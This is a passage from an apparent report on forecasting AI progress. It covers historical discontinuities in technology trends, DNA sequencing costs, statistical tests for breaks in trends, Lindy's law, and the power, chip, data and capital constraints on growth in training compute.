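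New principles can produce enormous jumps, but the evidence is mixed, and most of the time they probably don't. Superconductors, which carry electricity without resistance, work only below a certain temperature. The record had risen by about 0.4 kelvins a year to just under 30 kelvins, which seemed to be the limit under the accepted theory. In 1986 and 1987, physicists found ceramics that superconducted at 35 and then 93 kelvins, which showed that the limit was in the theory and not physical. But penicillin caused no discontinuity in American deaths from syphilis, and Grace found that the eight trends closest to basic physics were not especially prone to jumps.

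AI Impacts also suspected that jumps are more common in measures that nobody is trying hard to improve. When people care about a measure, they look for small improvements and usually find them, so progress is smoother. Shipping companies competed for the fastest Atlantic crossing, and the speed record rose in small steps. It jumped more often later, when airlines paid less attention to it. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in transatlantic passenger travel* calls this weak support for the idea. The Paris Gun's jump in altitude also fits, because the German army wanted to shell Paris from 75 miles away and the altitude was a by-product.

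Grace compared trends in features that are not a product's main purpose, such as a ship's size, with all other trends. Trends in such features had an average of 4.6 discontinuities each, compared with 0.7 for the rest. But six closely related trends in ship size and building height account for at least 37 of the 88 discontinuities in the collection, so the difference could be largely due to ships and buildings.

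Irregular trends jumped more often too. The researchers had read the earlier data in ten trends sometimes as linear and sometimes as exponential, and all ten contained a discontinuity. Trends with a consistent shape were about half as likely to have one. A forecaster can check for irregularity in advance, but the comparison is partly circular because a jump can make a trend look irregular.

Grace also found 15 trends with a sharp change in their growth rate, and in 14 of them at least one such change coincided with a discontinuity. Grace tentatively suggests that a forecaster who sees a jump should expect more fast progress. But that progress may not last long. Within about a century of the Pyramid of Djoser, the Egyptians had built a pyramid more than twice as tall, but then nobody built anything taller for almost four thousand years. Superconductors reached about 133 kelvins by 1993, and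 that record stood for more than 30 years for materials not under extreme pressure, according to Argonne National Laboratory's *Superconducting temperature record set at ordinary pressures*.

### The fall in DNA sequencing costs

DNA sequencing is one of the few technologies whose costs have fallen about as fast as AI's. Since 2001, the National Human Genome Research Institute (NHGRI), a US government agency, has tracked spending at the sequencing centers it funds. Wetterstrand and LoTempio give the whole series in *The NHGRI Genome Sequencing Cost Curve*.

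| Period | Cost per genome at start | Cost per genome at end | Average fall per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2001 to October 2007 | $95.3 million | $7.1 million | 35% |
| October 2007 to October 2011 | $7.1 million | $7,743 | 82% |
| October 2011 to May 2022 | $7,743 | $562 | 22% |

The trend broke when the centers changed methods. Until 2007 they used Sanger sequencing, which sorts copies of a DNA fragment by length inside a thin tube. From January 2008 the figures come from machines that read millions of fragments at the same time by recording flashes of light as each copy grows.

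If costs had kept falling at the earlier rate, a genome would have cost about $1.3 million in October 2011, roughly 170 times the actual cost. The centers had made 16 years of progress in four years, which put them 12 years ahead of the old trend. But they never made as much as two years of earlier progress in a single quarter. A researcher using AI Impacts' method would find a change of slope but no discontinuity in quarterly data, and a 12-year discontinuity in data collected once every four years.

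The size of the break also depends on the unit. The new machines read much shorter fragments, so NHGRI assumed they had to read each part of the genome 30 times, up from 6. The cost of raw DNA sequence therefore fell about five times further than the cost of a genome. The later figures also assume that scientists can put the fragments in order using an existing human genome as a guide, which the first sequencing project did not have.

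After 2011, costs fell more slowly than they had before the break. They dropped sharply again in 2015, from $4,211 to $1,363 in three months, when a new generation of machines arrived. Even so, by 2022 the lead over the old trend had shrunk from 12 years to less than 8.

People who followed the research had good reason to expect the break. In October 2004, NHGRI (2004) announced more than $38 million in grants for new sequencing methods. It expected some of these methods to cut the cost of sequencing a genome to about $100,000 within five years. One of the grants went to 454 Life Sciences, whose machines produced the first figures after the switch. The National Research Council's *The Genomic Revolution* (2006) estimated that one new method already cost about a ninth as much per letter of DNA as the conventional one.

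A trend line through the costs from 2001 to 2004 gives about $1.3 million for October 2009. The actual cost was $70,333, so NHGRI's target was far closer than the trend line. A target from an agency trying to promote a technology is not a neutral forecast, and one success doesn't show that such targets are usually reliable. But NHGRI's target came with named methods and working prototypes, which a forecaster could have checked.

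### Milder upward bends

Progress can also speed up without a sudden jump. Under Wright's law, a product whose cost falls by 20 percent with each doubling of cumulative production costs 33 percent of its original price after five doublings. If the rate rises to 35 percent from the start, the product costs 12 percent of its original price after the same five doublings. The faster growth in AI time horizons since 2024, which coincided with the arrival of reasoning models (language models trained to work through a problem at length before answering), looks more like a change in slope than a jump.

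*Non-Constant Learning Rates in Retrospective Experience Curve Analyses* (2015), from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, looked for such bends in eight energy-related technologies. In five of them, costs began to fall by a larger percentage with each doubling of cumulative production: compact fluorescent lamps, general fluorescent lighting, two kinds of ballast (which control the current in fluorescent lamps) and installed solar panels. The researchers believe that deployment programs, such as efficiency standards and subsidies, contributed to all five bends.

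These results suggest that assuming a constant learning rate is risky, but they are weak evidence of how often rates increase. Four of the five technologies are lighting equipment, so one change in the lighting industry could have affected several of them. The researchers also chose only technologies with a known history of deployment programs. Without a comparison group, they can't tell how many of the bends would have happened without the programs. A government may start a subsidy because a technology is already improving quickly, in which case the program would coincide with the bend without causing it.

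## Telling a break from noise and allowing for one in a forecast

The bends in lighting and solar costs were mild, and a few lucky years can make a steady trend look bent. A forecaster who sees a trend steepen has to decide whether to trust the new slope, and also has to allow for breaks that haven't happened yet.

### One line or two

The usual test fits the data twice, first with one straight line and then with two lines that meet at the supposed break. Each fit has a sum of squared errors (SSE), the squared distances between the points and the line added together. Two lines always fit at least as well as one, so the test asks whether they fit better by more than chance would explain. The econometrician Bruce Hansen gives the standard formula in a lecture, *Structural Breaks* (Hansen, 2012):

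F = [(SSE₁ − SSE₂) / k] / [SSE₂ / (n − m)]

SSE₁ is the sum of squared errors when one line is fitted, and SSE₂ is the sum when two are fitted. The number of points is n, the number of coefficients in the two-line fit is m, and k is how many of those coefficients the break adds. With 20 points and two joined lines, m is 3 and k is 1. If the trend has not changed and the errors are independent, F exceeds 4.45 only 5 percent of the time.

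Another approach charges each model for its complexity. The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) is

BIC = n × ln(SSE/n) + p × ln(n)

where p is the number of parameters, and the model with the lower score wins. Two joined lines need two more parameters than one line, a second slope and the date of the break. With 20 points, they have to cut the SSE by 26 percent to make up for that.

The most direct check is a hindcast, in which a forecaster fits a single line and a two-line model to the first 12 points, predicts the later ones, then adds a point and repeats. If the second line only followed noise, the two-line model will usually predict worse than the single line. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) uses this method. *AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially* (2026) instead fits an S-curve to the whole of METR's small dataset to find where growth starts to slow.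 Because it holds back no data, a good fit is little evidence that the curve would predict the next AI model's result.

### How often a test is wrong

Suppose developers release 20 AI models, one every four months, and the length of task they can handle doubles every eight months. Each measurement has an independent random error, typically a factor of two in either direction. At some point the doubling time falls to four months. The table shows the share of such series in which a test would miss the change.

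| When the slope doubles | Missed if the date is known in advance | Missed if the analyst searches for the date |
|---|---|---|
| After the 10th point | 14% | About 30% |
| After the 15th point | 42% | About 60% |
| After the 17th point | 73% | About 85% |

The figures come from the statistical theory of the F test, and those for tests that search for the break date are approximate. Both tests wrongly detect a break in 5 percent of series that have none. If the errors were half as large on the logarithmic scale (a factor of 1.4), the test would detect nearly every change at the midpoint. But an analyst searching for the date would still miss nearly half the changes after the 17th point.

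A recent break matters most for a forecast but is the hardest to detect. A single new model provides even less evidence. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* considers whether Anthropic's model Mythos broke the trend that began in 2024. Outside estimates put Mythos on trend on the Epoch Capabilities Index, but on Anthropic's own version of the index, it represented about six months of progress in two months.

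The interpretation of a test result also depends on how likely a break was beforehand. A commenter on *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend*, a post on the forum LessWrong, suggests starting with odds such as 4 to 1 in favor of a single line, or a 20 percent chance of a break. Suppose the only alternative to a single line is a doubled slope, and the analyst searches for the date of the break. If the slope could only have doubled at the midpoint, a positive test raises the chance of a break from 20 percent to 78 percent. If it could only have doubled after the 17th point, a positive test raises the chance to about 43 percent, and a negative one lowers it only to about 18 percent.

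### Choosing the date after seeing the data

The 5 percent false-alarm rate applies only if the analyst chose the date before looking at the data. In practice, people notice a bend and then test the date where it looks sharpest. In the 20-point example, an analyst who tries every date from the 3rd point to the 17th and keeps the best one will find F above 4.45 in nearly one in five series with no break. An analyst who uses BIC has the same problem and will choose two lines in about 11 percent of unbroken series, even when counting the date as a parameter.

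The remedy, according to the manual for the statistics program Stata, is to compare the largest value found with the largest value expected from unbroken data. In the example, F then has to exceed about 8.3. Short series can still mislead. Hansen tested a model of US economic growth on about 200 quarters of data. Under the standard theory, the probability that an unbroken series would look so broken was 0.8 percent. When Hansen simulated unbroken data to match the actual series, the probability rose to 10.6 percent.

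Climate scientists have had the same dispute over whether global warming has sped up. In *A recent surge in global warming is not detectable yet*, Beaulieu, Gallagher and colleagues (2024) searched one temperature record from 1970 to 2023 and found the largest change of slope in 2012. The rate of warming rose from 0.019°C to 0.029°C a year, an increase of 53 percent. Because temperatures vary from year to year and they had picked the date by searching the data, the increase would have had to exceed 100 percent to be statistically significant.

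Failing to detect a change did not show that there was none. Beaulieu and colleagues calculated that for a change starting in 2010, the smallest detectable increase would fall from 84 percent in 2024 to 58 percent in 2030 and 39 percent in 2040. They also expected that accounting for El Niño, a natural cycle that warms some years, would reveal a change sooner. In 2026 Grant Foster and Stefan Rahmstorf removed the estimated effects of El Niño, volcanoes and the sun and found a significant increase, which they reported in *Global Warming Has Accelerated Significantly*, a paper cited on the climate blog RealClimate (2026). Robert Lund, one of Beaulieu's co-authors, still urges caution in Live Science's *The warming trend nearly doubled after 2014*.

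Even a real break can be hard to date. In Hansen's example, one method put the break between 1979 and 1982 and another put it between 1981 and 2011, each with 90 percent confidence. The LessWrong analysis repeatedly dropped a random fifth of METR's data and fitted two lines to the rest. Half of the estimated dates fell between late February and early May 2024, but 5 percent fell at or before the start of 2023. The true uncertainty is probably larger, because every trial reused most of the same points with the same errors.

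### Why records are not independent observations

These tests assume that the error in one point is independent of the error in the next. Farmer and Lafond's random walk violates that assumption because each shock permanently moves the series. If the 20 points followed a random walk with constant drift, the ordinary test would find a break at the midpoint about half the time, even with the date fixed in advance. When Beaulieu and colleagues ignored the correlation between one year's temperature and the next, their method found several false changes in the warming rate after 1970.

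Many AI charts include only models that beat every earlier one, so each point depends on the earlier ones. Suppose developers release 20 equally capable models and a test measures each with some random error. On average, 3.6 of them will set a record (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 and so on up to 1/20), and a line through those records will rise even though the models haven't improved. One lucky score also makes the next record harder to set, and more frequent releases can look like faster progress. To check for these effects, Epoch AI repeated its analysis with all the main releases from three companies, and its overall conclusions held.

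Models also share training methods, and they all take the same tests. If METR's tasks of around four hours happen to be unusually easy for AI, every model that reaches that range will score too high. Results from 20 models can therefore provide much less information than 20 independent measurements. joelbkr lists luck as a possible explanation for the 2024 bend in METR's trend, but one that becomes less plausible as more data come in.

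If there was a break, Hansen recommends fitting the new slope only to the data after it. This avoids bias but makes the slope much less certain. In the 20-point example, a slope fitted to the last five points has a standard error eight times as large as one fitted to all 20. Keeping some data from before the break can therefore improve a forecast, even though it biases the slope.

### How long an unexplained trend will last

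No test can detect a break that hasn't happened yet. If a forecaster knows only a trend's age, Lindy's law gives a chance that it will end soon. Suppose the trend is T years old and will last N years in total. If the present is equally likely to fall anywhere in those N years, the fraction of the trend's life already over, T/N, is equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1. The trend ends within t years if N is less than T + t, which means that T/N is greater than T/(T + t). The chance of that is

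1 − T/(T + t) = t/(T + t)

When t equals T, the chance is one half, so the median guess for the trend's remaining life is its current age. The answer depends on T, so the forecaster has to decide when the trend began.

| Start of the trend | Age in 2026 | Chance it ends within two years |
|---|---|---|
| 2012, when neural networks took over image recognition | 14 years | 13% |
| 2017, when researchers introduced the transformer, the design behind most language models | 9 years | 18% |
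| 2019, the usual start date for the present era of AI | 7 years | 22% |
| 2024, when growth in time horizons sped up | 2 years | 50% |

Astral Codex Ten admits that people chose 2019 "sort of arbitrarily." The rows are about different trends, so they don't contradict one another. The first covers progress through neural networks in general, while the last covers one particular slope. A forecaster who extends the slope since 2024 is relying on a two-year-old trend and should use the 50 percent figure.

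Sevilla and Erdil (2022), in *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule*, extend the rule to trends that have broken before. If a trend has had S breaks in a fixed period of T years, the chance of no break in the next t years is

(1 + t/T)^(−(S + 1))

With one break (2024) in the seven years since 2019, the chance of getting through two more years without another is (7/9)², or 60 percent, so the chance of a break is 40 percent. If the bend in 2024 was only noise, there have been no breaks since 2019, and the chance of one in the next two years falls to 22 percent.

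### Gott's argument and its critics

The physicist J. Richard Gott used this reasoning in 1969 when he visited the eight-year-old Berlin Wall. He gave it an even chance of lasting between 2.7 and 24 more years, and it fell 20 years later. *Implications of the Copernican principle for our future prospects* (Gott, 1993) applied the argument to the human species. The Copernican principle is the idea that we should not assume we occupy a special place or time without evidence that we do. It implies a 95 percent chance that something will last for another 1/39 to 39 times its present age. Gott later checked this range against the 313 world leaders in power in May 1993. About 94.6 percent stayed in office for a time within it, with one case undecided.

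That success is less impressive than it seems. Ord (2023), in *The Lindy Effect*, shows that guesses based on the rule are too high as often as they are too low, whatever the real lifespans are. If we guessed every year that each person would live as long again as they already had, half the guesses would be too low and half too high, but most of those for babies and 80-year-olds would be badly wrong.

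The physicist Carlton Caves makes this the main objection in *Predicting future duration from present age* (Caves, 2008). Gott's argument is correct for something of unknown age picked at random. Once we know the age, the chance that it lasts another t years is

S(T + t) / S(T)

where S(x) is the share of such things that last at least x years. This matches Gott's rule only if S(x) is proportional to 1/x, as it would be for something with no typical lifespan. To make the point, Caves collected the ages of 24 dogs and offered to bet Gott $1,000 on each of the six that were over ten, saying that it would not live to twice its age. Gott declined, even at two-to-one odds in Gott's favor, and replied that the rule applied only to a dog chosen at random from the list. All six dogs had died by 2008, so Caves would have won every bet.

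Caves still considers the rule the best available when nobody can identify a relevant timescale. The philosophers Monton and Kierland, in *How to Predict Future Duration from Present Age*, defend its main idea similarly. If one geyser has been erupting for minutes and another for years, a visitor who knows nothing about geysers should expect the second to continue for longer. But they reject the rule when the observer did not arrive at a random time. For example, a wedding guest should not predict that a minute-old marriage will end within minutes. AI forecasters may have a milder version of this problem, because they became interested in these trends after progress became fast enough to notice.

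Ord justifies Lindy's law without assuming that we observe a trend at a random time. Suppose a trend has the same chance of breaking every year, but we don't know what that chance is. If every value from zero up to some maximum is equally likely, the average chance of surviving x years becomes proportional to 1/x as x grows, which gives Lindy's law. The yearly risk doesn't fall as the trend ages, but the trend's survival is evidence that the risk was low all along.

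The argument still supports a weaker version of the law if the risk rises slowly over time, but it fails if the risk rises exponentially, as it does for people in old age. A trend that uses up a finite resource at an exponential rate may face the same kind of risk, in which case its age is a poor guide to how much longer it will last.

### A forecast that allows for a break

Lindy's law gives the chance of a break but not its direction or size, so a forecaster has to supply those. If a measure of AI ability doubles every six months, an unbroken trend predicts four doublings in two years, or 16-fold growth. To allow for a break, a forecaster could take the 40 percent chance from Sevilla and Erdil's formula, divide it equally between slowing down and speeding up, and assume the break would come one year from now.

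| Path | Chance | Doubling time after the first year | Growth in two years | Time to grow 16-fold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continuation | 60% | 6 months | 16-fold | 2 years |
| Slowdown | 20% | 12 months | 8-fold | 3 years |
| Acceleration | 20% | 3 months | 64-fold | 18 months |

Suppose ordinary noise adds a typical error of one doubling to each path. The single line then has an 80 percent range from 6.6-fold to 39-fold growth. Mixing the three paths gives a range from 5.6-fold to 70-fold, but raises the median only from 16-fold to 17-fold. The range widens mostly at the top because doubling the growth rate for a year adds two doublings, while halving it removes only one.

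The result depends on guesses about the direction of a break. With a 30 percent chance of slowdown and a 10 percent chance of acceleration, the top of the range falls from 70 to about 48, while the bottom falls only from 5.6 to 4.9. A break also becomes more likely as the forecast gets longer. The same formula gives a 60 percent chance of a break over four years, so the single line describes the less likely outcome.

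This method should start from error ranges that reflect only ordinary noise. Farmer and Lafond's ranges come from hindcasts that already include breaks in trend, so adding separate chances of a break to them would count some of the risk twice.

### When a known cause should replace Lindy's law

Forecasters should rely on a known cause instead of Lindy's law when they have evidence that the cause affects the quantity being forecast and can estimate when it will take effect. The slowdown in computing growth that joelbkr and co-workers modeled could meet both conditions. Its effect on AI would depend on how much progress requires more computing power, which researchers can study directly.

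*METR time horizons now 10x/year*, a LessWrong post from early 2026, predicts that growth in time horizons will slow in 2026 or 2027. It argues that growth sped up because developers rapidly increased their spending on reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts. Once that spending makes up a large share of all computing spending, it can't keep growing so much faster than the rest. In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues still found a doubling time of about 3.6 months, which is the same tenfold growth a year. The slowdown could still come in 2027, but the cause alone was not enough to predict when it would start.

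A forecaster who is unsure about a possible cause of a break can give it partial weight. Suppose a calculation implies that a seven-year-old trend will run out of an essential input within five years. Lindy's law alone gives the trend a 7/12, or 58 percent, chance of lasting longer than that. If the forecaster is 80 percent confident in the calculation and uses Lindy's law otherwise, the chance is 20 percent of 58 percent, or about 12 percent.

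## Growth in the computing power used to train AI

AI depends on computing power, and forecasters have repeatedly asked whether it will run short. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, last updated in November 2026, estimates that the training compute of the largest language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, doubling every 5.2 months. The 90 percent confidence interval is fourfold to sixfold a year. The uncertainty compounds, so over six years fourfold growth multiplies compute by about 4,000 and sixfold growth by about 47,000.

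### How reliable the estimate is

Developers rarely publish their training compute, so Epoch AI often estimates it from a model's design and training data, or from the chips used and how long they ran. It considers its best estimates accurate to within a factor of 3 and its most speculative ones to within a factor of 30. For some closed models, such as Claude 3 Opus, Epoch AI inferred compute from benchmark scores. These estimates can't be used to test whether compute predicts ability.

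These errors matter less for the growth rate, because training compute has grown about 10,000-fold since 2020. Even if the estimates were too low by a factor of three for the earliest models and too high by the same factor for the latest, compute would still have grown about 3.4-fold a year.

Missing data are a bigger problem. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) examined 62 AI systems and found no estimate of training compute for 19 of the 27 closed ones, including every closed model from 2026. The largest training run that Epoch AI lists is still the one for xAI's Grok 4, from July 2025, at about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. If growth slowed in 2026, the public data might not show it yet.

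Grok 4 provides a test of Epoch AI's May 2024 recommendation to expect growth of four- to fivefold a year. GPT-3 used about 3 × 10²³ operations in May 2020. Fourfold annual growth from there gives about 3.5 × 10²⁶ by July 2025, and fivefold gives about 1.1 × 10²⁷. Grok 4 falls between the two. A forecaster in 2020 would have found this harder, because data from before GPT-3 gave growth rates from 3.2-fold to 6.9-fold a year, depending on which models the forecaster counted. By the end of 2023, predictions based on those rates differ by a factor of 15.

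The same analysis found that growth in the compute used to train the largest models slowed around 2018, to about 4.2-fold a year. The size of the slowdown depends on whether the data include AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, two game-playing systems that used unusually large amounts of compute for their time. One possible explanation is that early experiments used only a small part of the computing power available, so researchers could scale up quickly until they needed large clusters of their own. Epoch AI is not confident in this explanation, but growth could slow in a similar way again.

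### Where the growth comes from

Training costs have risen about 3.5-fold a year, and since 2023 the performance per dollar of AI chips has risen by 49 percent a year. Multiplying 3.5 by 1.49 gives 5.2-fold annual growth in compute, close to the measured rate. On a logarithmic scale, higher spending accounts for about three-quarters of the growth.

Epoch AI has also divided the growth since 2018 into three factors. Each year, chips became 1.41 times as fast, developers used 1.69 times as many of them, and training runs lasted 1.53 times as long. The increase in the number of chips accounted for the largest share of the growth, about 40 percent.

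Developers can get more chips if the industry makes more or if they take a larger share of its output. The table separates the two. The breakdown is approximate because the rates come from different periods. The last rate is what remains after dividing fivefold growth by the other three.

| Factor | Growth per year | How long it can continue |
|---|---|---|
| Industry spending on AI infrastructure | 1.7-fold | Until it takes up too much of the economy |
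| Chip performance per dollar | 1.5-fold | As long as new chips keep improving |
| Length of a training run | 1.4-fold | Until about 2027 |
| Share of the world's AI chips in the largest run | 1.4-fold | Until one developer can't get a larger share |

The length of a run has a ceiling because chips and training methods keep improving. A developer who wants the best possible model by a certain date can start early and train for longer, or wait and start with better chips and methods. If these improve at a combined logarithmic rate g, a run of T years is worth

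T × e^(−gT)

A longer training run gets more computing time but uses older hardware and training methods. The best length in years is T = 1/g, where g is the combined continuous growth rate of training efficiency and hardware performance per dollar. Epoch AI estimates that training efficiency triples each year and that hardware performance per dollar grows 1.35 times. Then g is ln(3) + ln(1.35), or about 1.4, and the best length is 0.71 years, or 8.6 months.

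If training runs kept lengthening at their recent rate, they would reach this length around May 2027, with a 90 percent interval from August 2025 to September 2029. They could go somewhat beyond it with little loss, since by the formula a full-year run is only about 6 percent worse than the best one. But if runs stop getting longer and nothing else changes, growth in compute falls from fivefold to about 3.6-fold a year.

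Developers could make up the difference by using more chips at once, but they would then reach the limit of the available supply sooner. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, a 2025 report commissioned by Google DeepMind, estimated that a leading training run occupied about 2.5 percent of the world's AI computing capacity while it was running. If compute for the largest run grows fivefold a year, the world's capacity grows 2.5-fold a year, and runs stay the same length, that share would double every year and reach 20 percent in three years, around 2028.

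The leading companies' total computing power faces a similar limit. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), OpenAI and Anthropic together had 15 to 20 percent of the world's operating AI compute at the end of 2025. If they start at 20 percent and quadruple their compute every year while the world's supply triples, they will have about 80 percent within five years. After that, their compute can't grow much faster than the world's supply.

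Once training runs stop getting longer and developers stop gaining a larger share of the chip supply, training compute can grow only as fast as that supply, about 2.5-fold a year. If spending also stops growing, further growth can come only from better chips, and it eventually falls to about 1.5-fold a year. At that rate, a tenfold increase in compute would take almost six years, compared with about 17 months now.

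### Electric power

The largest AI data centers use about a gigawatt of power, enough for roughly a million American homes. Epoch AI and EPRI, a research institute for the electricity industry, expect the largest training runs in 2030 to use 4 to 16 gigawatts.

Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the record for power capacity at a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. At that rate, a record of 1 gigawatt at the end of 2026 would grow to 4 gigawatts in the summer of 2028 and 16 in the spring of 2030. Developers can also divide a training run among several sites, and *AI in 2030* forecasts that they will do so more often.

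The world has enough electricity for AI data centers, which *AI in 2030* projects will use between 1 and 2 percent of it by 2030. Getting a large amount of power to one place quickly is difficult, so many developers build their own gas-fired plants. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* describes these plants as relatively cheap and fairly quick to build. Power needs therefore add delay and cost, but they are unlikely to stop growth before 2030.

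Local opposition could make the delays longer. On November 3, 2026, voters in ten US states decided 41 local measures on data centers, by CNBC's count, and sided against the industry in nearly all of them (*Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure*, Political Wire, 2026). The industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota, according to *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Capital B, 2026). Opponents complained about electricity and water bills, water use and air pollution.

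These votes are good evidence that many communities don't want data centers nearby, but they don't measure national opinion, because places with organized opposition are more likely to hold a vote. A developer who loses a vote can build somewhere else, but that takes time, and each rejection leaves fewer sites with a good power connection.

### Construction and chip factories

A gigawatt data center takes about two years to build. The sites that Epoch AI tracked take between 1 and 3.6 years to reach one gigawatt from the start of construction, though some of these figures rely on planned completion dates. In 2025, Epoch AI estimated how this delay grows with the amount a company invests in computing power.

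| Investment in compute | Main constraint | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Less than $30 million | Renting chips | Almost none |
| $30 million to $1 billion | Buying chips | About 6 months |
| $3 billion | Building a data center | 1–2 years |
| $10 billion to $30 billion | Building a very large data center or power plant | 2–3 years |
| $30 billion | Upgrading a chip factory | 2 years |
| $300 billion | Building a new advanced chip factory | 4–5 years |

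Each tenfold increase in compute adds about a year of delay. This slows growth because investors want to see what the last expansion earned before they pay for one ten times larger. The delay can be shortened, as xAI showed by building its first Colossus data center in 122 days, but companies have much less experience building chip factories that fast.

Suppose a chipmaker orders a factory today and opens it in four and a half years. If the supply of computing power keeps growing 2.5-fold a year, the industry will by then be selling about 60 times as much per quarter as now. Better chips will provide part of that increase. The rest will require more manufacturing capacity, which chipmakers have to commit to years before they know whether anyone will buy the chips.

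Growth in chip supply has already slowed once. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grew about sixfold in 2023 and has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and could reflect a pause between generations of chips. Individual suppliers can still expand quickly. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that Broadcom doubled the computing power of its shipments of TPUs, the AI chips designed by Google, between the second and third quarters of 2026.

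Demand for AI computing power is growing faster than supply. The hourly price of renting an AI chip rose about 30 percent between the start of 2026 and May. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) estimates that demand for tokens, the small pieces of text that models read and write, is growing about tenfold a year, while the world's capacity to supply them is growing three- to fourfold. Training therefore competes with serving customers for the same chips. Chip manufacturing already limits supply, which has so far led to higher prices and longer waits.

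### Training data and communication between chips

A shortage of data could make additional compute less useful. *AI in 2030* found that datasets for general-purpose models had recently grown 2.7-fold a year. In 2024 Pablo Villalobos and colleagues estimated the usable stock of public human text at about 300 trillion tokens. Alibaba trained Qwen3 on about 36 trillion tokens in 2025. If datasets kept growing 2.7-fold a year, a model would need the whole stock around 2027.

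This is a hard limit for models that learn only from human text, but other training methods may get around it. Models can also learn from images and video, or from text that other models have written. Reinforcement learning lets developers use compute to generate more training data from a model's own attempts at problems. This works best when a computer can check the answer, as in mathematics and programming. How far it extends to other kinds of work is less certain.

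Communication between chips comes closest to being a physical limit on the size of training runs. A training run is a long sequence of steps, and the chips have to exchange results after each one. Adding chips makes the calculations in each step faster but doesn't make signals travel faster. *Data movement bottlenecks to large-scale model training* (2024) estimates that moving data will become a serious obstacle for training runs beyond about 2 × 10²⁸ operations, with an absolute "latency wall" at about 2 × 10³¹.

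If compute grows fivefold a year from Grok 4's level, the largest run will reach the lower figure in late 2027 and the higher one in early 2032. Developers might postpone both dates by processing more data in each step, so that a run needs fewer steps. It is uncertain how far they can do this before the extra data stop helping.

### Capital

Four companies, Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta, pay for much of the construction. They spent about $410 billion on capital projects in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware (2026). Plans that Fortune (2026) reported in October total as much as $740 billion for 2026, 80 percent more than in 2025. The table extends that growth to 2030 and compares the spending with US gross domestic product (GDP), assuming that GDP is $32 trillion in 2026 and grows by 5 percent a year, including inflation.

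| Year | Spending by the four companies | Equivalent share of US GDP |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $410 billion | 1.3% |
| 2026 | $740 billion | 2.3% |
| 2027 | $1.3 trillion | 4% |
| 2028 | $2.4 trillion | 7% |
| 2029 | $4.3 trillion | 12% |
| 2030 | $7.8 trillion | 20% |

All investment in the United States, including houses, roads and factories, comes to about a fifth of GDP. For the trend to hold, four companies alone would have to spend that much by 2030. Some of their spending is abroad and some has nothing to do with AI, but neither changes the conclusion much. The Information cites a McKinsey projection that demand for data centers will reach 156 gigawatts by 2030, which could require almost $7 trillion of investment in total. If the trend continued, the four companies would spend more than that in a single year.

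National income limits spending, so spending growth of 80 percent a year will almost certainly end before 2030 unless AI makes the economy grow much faster. Rising costs are likely to slow spending before companies reach that limit.

Until recently, the largest cloud companies could pay for construction out of their earnings. In June 2026, Epoch AI calculated that capital spending by five of them (the same four and Oracle) was growing by about 70 percent a year, while the cash from their operations was growing by 23 percent. It expected spending to exceed cash in the third quarter, but Advisor Perspectives (2026) reports that this happened in the second. The companies are still very profitable, but further growth depends increasingly on outside money. According to The Decoder, Alphabet raised $85 billion by issuing shares.

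Lenders have so far been willing to finance AI computing power. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traced nearly $50 billion of debt for computing equipment and data centers that Anthropic will use. Anthropic announced the project when its revenue was less than $9 billion a year. Most of the equipment loans pay 5.75 percent interest because Broadcom, which profits from the sale, has promised to cover much of any loss. Investors who lent without that promise and are repaid last receive 8.5 percent.

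Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on growth. The evidence supports this conclusion for projects of tens of billions of dollars, but it comes from one fast-growing company whose suppliers helped it. Broadcom and Google can't guarantee ever-larger loans without taking on much of the risk themselves, and a fall in demand for AI would hurt their sales and trigger their guarantees at the same time.

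Investors became more cautious in the fall of 2026. The technology-heavy Nasdaq Composite fell 5.5 percent on November 5, to about 12 percent below its October record. *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year* (Reuters, 2026) reported worries about financing, the returns on AI spending and slower data center construction after the midterm elections. The PHLX index of chip companies lost a quarter of its value in October and November, according to 24/7 Wall St. (2026).

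Lower share prices make it more expensive to raise money by selling shares, but they don't stop projects already under way. In late October, Bloomberg counted more than $3 trillion in future spending commitments by the five cloud companies, including leases of up to 30 years. If investors remain cautious, the effect should appear first in new orders for 2028 and later.

Compute would keep growing even if spending stopped growing. Suppose the total computing power of chips bought each year has been growing 2.5-fold annually, and spending then stays level while performance per dollar keeps improving by 49 percent a year. Ignoring chips that wear out, the world's total would grow about 1.9-fold in the first year and 1.7-fold in the second, because each year's purchases add to the existing stock.

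### Earlier forecasts

Forecasters have both overestimated and underestimated this growth. In 2018 Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez of OpenAI found that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012. If compute had kept growing at that rate after AlphaGo Zero in 2017, the largest run of early 2023 would have used thousands of times as much as GPT-4 did. In *AI and Compute* (2022), Andrew Lohn and Micah Musser argued that the 3.4-month doubling was too expensive to sustain. They were right, but compute still grew four- to fivefold a year afterward.

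Villalobos and colleagues predicted in 2022 that developers would use up the supply of high-quality text before 2026. In 2024 they moved the date to between 2026 and 2032, partly because filtered web pages had turned out to be nearly as useful as books and edited articles, and because models could train on the same text several times. The original forecast underestimated how well developers could adapt, and it is too early to judge the later one.

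In August 2024 Epoch AI examined limits from electric power, chips, data and communication delays, and concluded that training compute could keep growing fourfold a year through 2030. Nothing since then has contradicted this, though the lack of data on the newest models makes it hard to check.

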